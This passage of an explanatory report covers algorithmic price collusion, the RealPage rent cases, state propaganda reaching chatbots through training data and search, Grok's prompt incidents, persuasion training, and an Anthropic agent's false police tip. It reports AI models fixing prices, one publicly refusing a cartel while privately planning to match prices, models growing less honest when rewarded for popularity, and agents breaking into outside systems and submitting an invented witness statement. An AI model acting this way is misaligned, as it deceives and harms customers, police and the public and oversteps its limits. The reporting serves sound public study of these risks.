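Frick's results fall in between. Learned punishments made undercutting unprofitable in only 36 per cent of his simulations. In the rest, a seller could have gained by cutting its price, but typically by a few hundredths of a per cent. Managers are unlikely to notice a loss that small, which weakens the usual reason for dismissing mistaken high prices, that a firm would soon notice the lost profit and replace the program. Customers pay the high price whether it results from learned punishments or from a mistake.

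It is less clear whether the simulations resemble the software firms use. The 2025 survey found little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, and firms rarely disclose how their programs work.

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu found some evidence in an actual market, petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017 and stations must report every price change to the authorities. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as much more frequent price changes. Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted. This is what one would expect if the software weakened competition, since a program that only forecast demand better should also have helped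 a station with no rivals. The study can't show what the programs had learned, and the researchers may have misclassified some stations.

### Language models as sellers

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, doesn't have to learn pricing from scratch, because its training text contains a great deal about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the two-seller experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4. Each seller was given up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The sellers could not communicate and were not told that their competitor was a machine.

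The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each one 21 times for 300 periods. One version included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability". The other included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices, with profits close to those of a monopoly. A manager could easily have written either version without thinking about competitors.

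To find out why the models kept prices up, Fish and colleagues examined the models' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, though most of those expressed a wish to avoid one. This is weak evidence, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its choices. So the researchers restarted the runs from earlier points, replacing a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. Fish and colleagues later found similar results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

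These experiments largely answer the objection about time, since 300 price changes at five-minute intervals take about a day. They also suggest that competition can still disrupt collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices rose by 22 per cent with two patient language-model sellers and by 36 per cent with three, but by only 3 per cent with five. A language model paired with a Q-learning program stayed near the competitive price for 1,000 periods. Fish and colleagues found that collusion survived some differences between the sellers' software, so using different programs probably helps only when they respond to prices in very different ways.

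When language models can write to each other, they sometimes openly agree on prices. In a 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, three models ran simulated vending-machine businesses and could email each other under pseudonyms. They were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others accepted, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, one of the models GPT-5.6 Sol had undercut, finished with the highest average balance.

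Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 4. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business evaluation after describing the practice as unethical. Unlike Q-learning programs, the model could evidently recognise price-fixing as wrong, but it fixed prices anyway. In one case it also openly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing in AI safety*. American law treats joining a cartel very differently from privately deciding to match competitors' prices, at least when people do it.

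### Why antitrust law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Managers who agree on prices with a competitor can go to prison. Two petrol station owners who only watch each other's signs are within the law, even if their customers pay as much as they would have under a secret deal.

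Part of the reason is practical, since any sensible seller thinks about how her competitors will react, and a judge could hardly order her to stop. The judge could instead order her to charge the competitive price, but would have to calculate it and revise it whenever costs changed. An agreement, by contrast, is a separate act that people can refrain from. Calvano and colleagues add that authorities have tolerated tacit collusion partly because they thought people very rarely managed it.

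Independent pricing programs weaken this last reason considerably. If software can collude tacitly in many markets, a rule that prohibits only agreements will miss much of the harm. Investigators who search the firms' emails will find that each firm bought a program and set it to make money. The firms need not have jointly intended high prices, or even known that their programs had stopped competing.

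An authority could examine a firm's pricing program instead of looking for a conversation between competitors. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) called for a change in policy, along with Joseph Harrington, an economist who had earlier proposed prohibiting certain pricing algorithms. The authority could demand the program, run it in a simulated market and cut a competitor's price to see how the program responds. Nobody can run this test on a manager, who may not know what he would have done and has good reason to lie about it.

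A program that lowers its price after a competitor does may just be competing, so a ban on every such response would also forbid ordinary price matching, which is good for customers. Investigators would have to show that the program retaliates to bring prices back up, and a court would have to be very confident in their simulation. Regulating the instructions given to a language model looks even harder, because neither version used by Fish and colleagues would look to a lawyer like an invitation to collude.

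Firms may not be able to defend themselves by saying they didn't understand their pricing algorithms. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." In Glad's view, a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

### RealPage and the landlords' pooled data

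The best-known American case about pricing software did involve agreements, according to the government. RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest provider of commercial software for setting rents in American apartment buildings. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued it, and in January 2025 they added six large property managers as defendants.

According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used confidential information from competing landlords, such as signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, to recommend rents for each landlord's flats. By contrast, a Q-learning seller's only information about its competitors is the prices they have charged.

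The government alleged two kinds of agreement under Section 1. It said that landlords had agreed with RealPage to share sensitive information and let the company use it for pricing, and that by adopting the same software they had also agreed to align how they set rents. The government did not need to prove that all the landlords had met in secret, because each had signed a contract with RealPage. It also accused the company of monopolising the market for such software.

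People had designed the software to work this way. It included "guardrails", rules that overrode its normal calculations and tended to push rents above the competitive level. Competing landlords also discussed pricing strategy at RealPage meetings. According to the complaint, both the landlords and the company knew that the software would align rents, and they explained the effect by saying that a rising tide lifts all ships. If the allegations are true, they intended to align their prices but probably were not hostile to tenants.

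ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation prompted the first lawsuits, reports that one landlord told RealPage it had raised rents by more than 25 per cent within 11 months of adopting the software. Such an increase could attract landlords to the product, but rents may have been rising in the area anyway, so the figure does not show how much of the increase the software caused. A lawyer for RealPage said that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

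RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Newsday reported. A judge approved the settlement in 2026. Its main terms limit what the software can use and how it can work:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may not use competitors' confidential data, apart from narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
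- The existing models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
- If the software limits how far a rent can change, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must choose it individually.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation.
- RealPage may not survey landlords for confidential data or discuss pricing strategies at its meetings.

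A monitor will check compliance for three years. The settlement lasts seven years, though it can end after four if the Justice Department considers further oversight unnecessary, according to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*.

The terms remove the shared information but don't prevent tacit collusion. Landlords can still use programs that respond to advertised rents, and Calvano's sellers needed only visible prices to collude.

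Landlords settled separately. Greystar, one of the largest in the country, agreed to pay several states $7 million, and LivCor, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states the same amount, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Willow Bridge, a property manager in Dallas, reached a deal with the Justice Department in July 2026. North Carolina's own case was still active when the judge approved RealPage's federal settlement, according to WSOC-TV.

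Tenants had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They cover people who rented a flat in a building licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). No American court has therefore ruled, after a trial, on whether RealPage and its customers broke the law.

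### New laws in California and New York

AB 325 amended California's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, with effect from January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. It applies to every industry and, as Pillsbury points out, has no exception for public data, so a shared program that reads only advertised prices can be covered too.

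The law forbids using or distributing such a program as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was probably already illegal. It goes further by forbidding anyone who uses or distributes one to coerce others into adopting its recommended prices, an offence that requires no agreement (Alston & Bird, 2025). The legislature did not define "coerce", but its papers suggest that penalising a firm for ignoring a recommendation would count.

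AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs in federal court have had to allege more than that competitors' prices moved together, because each competitor might have acted alone. A plaintiff in California now has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. According to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026), this rule applies to every Cartwright Act conspiracy claim, whether or not it involves software. More plaintiffs should therefore get to examine defendants' documents and code.

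According to Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms*, AB 325 probably makes little new conduct illegal, since a violation still requires either conspiracy or coercion. That is certainly true for two firms that each use their own program. The firms in Calvano's experiment, for example, do not share an algorithm, coerce anyone or conspire. If they were in California, their customers could perhaps sue more easily than before, but would probably lose once the documents showed that there had been no agreement.

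New York's law is stricter but covers only housing. Since December 2025 it has prohibited landlords from setting rents with software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting information on rents or leases from several landlords, processing it with an algorithm and recommending terms. The law treats a landlord who does this knowingly or with reckless disregard as having agreed not to compete, so a prosecutor doesn't have to find a separate promise between landlords. But it too applies only when a program collects information from more than one landlord.

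### Exploitation or inefficiency

Economists usually object to high prices of this kind because they are inefficient, but inefficiency is the smaller part of what customers lose. In the example of the €1 product, raising the price from €1.47 to €1.78 costs customers about €27 per period. Of this, €20 goes to the two firms, and whether that transfer is wrong is a question of fairness. The other €7 is the inefficiency. It benefits nobody, because about 11 of the 100 potential customers stop buying a product that was worth more to them than it cost to make.

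Wertheimer judges whether a price is exploitative by comparing it with the price a competitive market would produce. By that standard, each customer pays 31 cents too much. Customers are unlikely to find out, because the price they see is much like a nearby seller's. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, received a letter that named a sum, which some of them could dispute.

The comparison is harder to apply to real firms because the firms in the model have no fixed costs. A real shop has to pay rent and might go bankrupt if it charged the competitive price given by the formula. Some of the apparent overcharge could therefore be what the shop needs to stay open.

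Exploitation also involves taking advantage of people, usually through some weakness in their position. A tenant whose lease ends next month has to live somewhere, and moving may mean a new school for her children. One of RealPage's models predicted how likely a tenant was to renew at a particular rent, which partly reflects how hard it would be for her to leave. If the software did raise rents above the competitive level, as the government alleged, the charge of exploitation is much stronger for her than for someone buying a soft drink, who can drink water if the price is too high.

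If a shop owner installs a pricing program in good faith and doesn't know why his profits have risen, it is harder to say that he exploits anyone. He benefits from an unfair price but hasn't taken advantage of anybody in the usual sense. That excuse becomes much weaker once he learns that the program keeps prices up by retaliating against competitors and decides to leave it running.

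## Chatbots that spread propaganda nobody told them to spread

Chatbots can come to favour a government without anyone planning it, much as the sellers' software in the pricing experiments raised prices without being told to collude. Chatbot developers mostly want answers that people will trust, but several leading chatbots give more flattering answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English, and some have repeated Russian falsehoods as news.

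Propaganda can enter a chatbot's answers through its training text, the rewards used in training, its instructions or its search results, which different people control. The language model first learns from a huge collection of text, most of it from the web, by repeatedly predicting how a passage continues. Its developer then trains it further by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. When somebody asks a question, the model also receives standing instructions from the deployer, called the system prompt, and often a few web pages that a search has just found.

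### State media in the training text

Chinese newspapers regularly print articles that follow a script from the central government. Officials write the scripts for Chinese readers, but programs that collect web text to train AI models pick up the articles too. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) follows this material from the web into commercial chatbots in six studies. It starts with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and adds 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of President Xi Jinping.

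To measure how much of this text reaches training data, the researchers searched the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the state-coordinated articles. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, overlapped so much that human readers usually suspected copying. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the keyword. Among pages about football or the weather, the share was near the average.

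There were 41 times as many of these matches as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it counts copies of state text on any website but only Wikipedia's own pages. Including copies of Wikipedia's text lowers the ratio to 12 to 1. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from a known government or news site, so most had already spread elsewhere.

Companies rarely disclose what they train their commercial models on, so the team tested whether the models had memorised text from the state-coordinated articles. They chose 1,000 typical 20-word phrases, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it could supply the rest almost word for word. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, which was at least as high as their rate for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. A model is unlikely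 to reproduce so many phrases by chance, so they were probably in the training data. The test does not show whether this material affected the models' answers.

Another of the studies did test this, by changing the training text and measuring the result, and it provides the only direct evidence that state media cause a slant. The researchers used Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone can download and modify, whose training data contained very little Chinese. They trained copies of it further on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One copy received scripted news, another received unscripted but state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and a third received ordinary web pages. Each copy then answered 144 political questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the government.

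After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages both answered that it is, but the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the government, and the scripted news had the largest effect.

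The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. It also probably overstates the effect the same number of articles would have on a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on them at the end of its training, when new text has the most influence, whereas a commercial model is trained on them mixed in with billions of other pages.

### The same question in two languages

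A model relies more on Chinese training text when it answers in Chinese. If commercial models have learned from state media, their answers about the Chinese government should therefore be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In November 2023, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each had been written in. For questions about China, the assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

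In 2024 the researchers tested more models, with GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet and 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5. The share was higher for each company's larger model, at 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o.

The pattern also appeared with 952 questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or Chinese question-and-answer sites about Xi or the Communist Party. The researchers found that half of Chinese-language users' requests to ChatGPT on political subjects were for text to use in school essays or at work, so a slanted answer can end up in a student's essay.

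These comparisons show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than others do, even without the Publicity Department's influence. To test more widely whether government media policy explains the difference, the researchers chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Norway, that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. In such a country, one government's media policy affects most of the text in the language. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about the countries' leaders and institutions, in both the national language and English.

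The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favourable one. For the freest countries, there was little difference, or the local-language answers were more critical. Patriotism does not explain this well, since people in free countries are presumably patriotic too. The pattern did not hold for questions about the United States or China, so the models are not just more polite in some languages. The result is still a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from free ones in many other ways, including how much text they put online.

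The evidence that state text slants commercial models is strong but circumstantial. Researchers have shown that state text can shift a model, that commercial models were probably trained on such text, and that the slant appears where one would expect it. Only the companies could test the link directly, by retraining a commercial model without the state articles and comparing the answers.

Newer models have the same problem. Waight and colleagues reran three of the studies with current models and published the results on a companion website. Every model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, local-language answers tended to be more favourable where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The newer models had also memorised far more of the state phrases.

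### Influence without intent, and who could prevent it

Security researchers call it data poisoning when somebody plants text in training data to change how a model behaves. Waight and colleagues consider the mechanism they describe similar, except that it "does not necessarily require intent". Chinese officials meant to persuade the public, which is enough to make the scripts propaganda under Ross's definition. But they did not need to think about American chatbots, and Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been unintentional.

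The developers collected text that was plentiful and free, which did not require them to take a side. State media is often both, while many independent newspapers charge for access, and some, including the *New York Times*, have sued to stop AI companies from using their articles without payment. The researchers also found signs that official texts about vaccine schedules influence models in the same way, so the mechanism is not limited to propaganda.

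Propaganda repeated by an American chatbot may have a worse effect on readers than the original article, because nothing warns them whose view they are reading. Someone who opens a Party newspaper knows whose view it prints and can allow for that. Users of DeepSeek-R1 also have some warning, though less, because the model comes from a Chinese company that Beijing regulates directly. Its answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 per cent of the questions.

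Developers can remove some of the material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered Russian state propaganda, including websites under European Union sanctions, out of the training text for its own model. In the Chinese case, however, filtering out known government and news sites would remove only about 12 per cent of the matches. To find the rest, a developer would have to search for copied passages, as the researchers did.

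Filtering also can't restore what censors have deleted. Suppose a country's web has 500 favourable and 500 critical pages about its president. The state publishes 500 more favourable pages, which raises the favourable share from 50 to 67 per cent, and then deletes 400 of the critical ones, which raises it to 91 per cent. A developer who removes every page the state wrote is left with 500 favourable and 100 critical pages, so 83 per cent are still favourable. Only the government could undo that part of the slant, by ending the censorship, and influence over foreign chatbots gives it another reason to keep censoring. A user can ask the same question in two languages and compare the answers, but would first have to suspect a problem.

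### Web search and the Pravda network

Training text takes months to affect a chatbot, because the developer has to build a new model from it, but a web search can give the chatbot a story published an hour ago.

The best-known attempt to exploit this may be the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that began to appear in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea as the network's administrator. The sites only copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages, and they published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

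The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably writing for machines, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive and propagandist in Moscow, has spoken openly of this aim. He told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has repeated Dougan's stories, but that does not mean he speaks for it.

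*A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (NewsGuard, March 2025) reported a test of ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked each chatbot about each story three times, using a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and a request written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the falsehood, 48.22 per cent debunked it, and the rest did neither.

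This does not show that the network caused the errors. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false story, but only 56 linked to the network's articles, and some of those may have been refuting them, as chatbots occasionally did. Two of the chatbots gave no sources, so links undercount the network's influence. But a chatbot could also have found the same stories in the Russian outlets that the network copies.

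In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less to worry about. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, putting each question to each chatbot four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited the network, but only four of them used it to support a falsehood.

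The two studies' results differ so much partly because their prompts were different. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a user who wanted misinformation, and some were designed to get round the chatbots' safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the false claim with a warning. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, but their own study was small and included some broad claims that reputable outlets had already debunked.

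They attribute the remaining errors to "data voids", topics on which there is little reliable information to find. All 34 links to the network came in response to narrow questions, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. NewsGuard's question about why President Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, shows how this can happen. He had not banned it, and the app had never been available in Ukraine. Few journalists write about bans that did not happen, but the Pravda network had several articles claiming that this one did. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the story.

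Data voids and deliberate manipulation can both be part of the explanation, as Lawfare also argues. Alyukov and colleagues reason that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, while this one translates everything. But a network that publishes 3.6 million articles a year will fill many voids without targeting them. The researchers' evidence does weaken NewsGuard's claim that the network has infected chatbots in general. Neither study isolated the effect of training data, so neither shows whether the network has influenced the models themselves.

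In May 2025 chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24 per cent of the time, counting non-answers, down from about 52 per cent in March, according to NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). But a wider NewsGuard audit later that year found that chatbots repeated false claims 35 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent a year earlier, as Mezha reported. NewsGuard attributed the increase to web search, because chatbots that used to decline to answer now searched for an answer and sometimes found a false one.

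By July 2026 the leading chatbots were handling foreign propaganda fairly well. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard in which six chatbots answered 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories, and they left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that some search engines show above their results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories. All the questions were in English, so the experiment could not detect a slant in other languages.

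NPR also reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found more errors where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. This supports the data-void explanation.

Deployers have the most control over this route, because they choose which sources the search can use and when the chatbot should decline to answer. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had gotten wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Blocking the network's websites would help less, since new ones keep appearing and the Russian originals would remain. Journalists can fill some gaps in coverage, and Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Users can get slightly better answers by asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again. Mike Caulfield,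 a digital literacy expert, told NPR that the second answer is usually better.

### Grok's instructions

A deployer can change a chatbot's politics in minutes by editing its system prompt. In 2025 such edits went wrong more than once at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI both developed and deployed the chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when people had asked about something else. In a statement carried by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, which had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI did not name the person. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for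 an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

Somebody did tell Grok what to say in May. If xAI's account is right, that person is the obvious candidate for the propagandist on Ross's definition, and the chatbot was a means of distribution. xAI was at fault for letting one employee reach so many people without anyone else's approval. It promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock.

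Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, this time apparently without anyone having asked it to. xAI said that an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. To find the cause, the company removed parts of the instructions and observed whether the behaviour changed. In the statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to understand the tone and language of a post and reflect them in its reply, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

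The second line is harmless for a post about football. But a reply that reflects the tone of an antisemitic post will be antisemitic too, and the first line removes a reason to hold back. This fits Musk's comment that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On this account, extremist users supplied the views and xAI's instructions led Grok to match them.

The accidental update may not be the full explanation, however. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI's tests may have correctly identified the old lines as the trigger, but the company had also chosen to loosen Grok's restraints that weekend. After the failure in May, it knew how much damage a few words in a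 prompt could do. That looks like negligence at least, and like recklessness if anyone at xAI recognised the danger and went ahead.

Publishing the prompt, the remedy from May, lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, but it is much less useful if other code can add lines that are not in the published version. xAI could have tested the complete instructions on a few hundred hostile posts before releasing the update, which no user or government could have done.

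### Rewarding votes, sales and attention

A developer or deployer can also train a model to win people over. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this makes models less honest. They used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models turned Amazon product descriptions into advertisements for electronics, biographies of American congressional candidates into campaign statements, and news articles into social media posts. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

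In training, a model wrote two versions of each message. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom commented on the versions and chose one. The researchers trained the model to produce the version that the majority preferred. In a variation that they call text feedback, it also learned to predict the comments. Training with text feedback reduces this quantity:

loss = −log P(winning message) − λ × [log P(comment 1) + … + log P(comment 20)]

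P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, determines how much the comments count. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write what the audience preferred and better at predicting the audience's comments. As in Facebook's ranking formula, no term depends on whether the message is true.

The researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. Simulated audiences compared each trained model's messages with those of its untrained version, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for falsehoods. The table shows the results for text feedback.

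| Arena and model | Win rate against untrained version | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with false information rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. In one case, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80. Llama's posts, however, became more popular and more accurate.

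The trained models' campaign statements also became more populist. An untrained model had called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions wrote of the "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The share of populist statements rose from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama. These statements are closer to propaganda than an advertisement with a false detail is, because they serve a political cause and cast opponents as a threat. They are not necessarily false, however, and El and Zou acknowledge that populism can express what people really think.

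The evidence for the sales arena is weak. The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Most of the 14.0 per cent rise also comes from a single low reading. GPT-4o checked Llama's advertisements three times and found misleading claims in 1.76, 2.54 and 2.54 per cent of them before training, and in 2.73, 2.54 and 2.54 per cent afterwards. Qwen's advertisements did become more misleading on average, but they hardly sold any better.

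A more general limitation is that the audiences were simulated. Unlike real customers and voters, they could not look up a claim, remember that the last product broke, or punish a lie. El and Zou did have human participants compare pairs of Llama's product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. This shows that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, but not that the falsehoods contributed to it.

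The results also depended on the simulated audience. When the researchers repeated the experiment with people described by age, income and similar facts instead of a biography, the trained models won at least as often on average. But bad behaviour rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons, down from 18 of 20 with the first audience. Populism and misleading advertisements still increased on average, while false claims in campaign statements did not. The experiments show that rewarding popularity can make a model less honest, but not that it always will.

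A campaign or company that trains a model this way can most easily prevent the problem, for instance by checking messages for false claims and not rewarding those that contain them. The audience is unlikely to notice that a death toll is wrong by two. Developers can refuse to allow some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through its online service, the company's safeguards rejected the job because it concerned elections, although OpenAI had no similar barrier for sales or social media. But OpenAI can enforce such a rule only on models it keeps on its own computers. El and Zou trained Qwen and Llama on the same kind of election material themselves.

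## AI agents that filed a false police tip and entered outside systems in 2026

A chatbot's falsehood does little harm until somebody believes it. An AI agent can do harm more directly, because it carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as browsing websites, running code or submitting forms. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had interfered with real organisations, though nobody at either company had wanted this. One agent gave the police an invented witness statement about an unsolved killing, and others broke into companies' computers.

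### The Philadelphia tip

In July 2026 Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, visited randomly selected web pages, made up example tasks and carried them out. At about 11.30 p.m. on 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police ask the public for information about open homicide cases, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The page was about a real killing and had a tip form, which the model filled in and submitted.

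Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the text of the tip. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It named the street given on the page and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but left no name or contact details, so they could not have replied. The page contained no description of the killer.

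Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. They were evidently written with passwords and money in mind, and a tip form requires neither. A false statement to the police is arguably "destructive", but the instructions left the model to work that out. According to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of its models' failures, but that better wording can't be the only safeguard because real users give ambiguous instructions every day.

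The website recorded the tip, but the notification went to spam and no investigator saw it. Anthropic found the submission in its test logs on 28 September. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, and published its report two days later.

The police called Anthropic's delay in reporting the false tip "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. The slow detection seems the more serious failure, because the company had let an agent act on live public websites without promptly checking what it sent them. In a statement carried by Fortune's *Anthropic's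 Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), the police said that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

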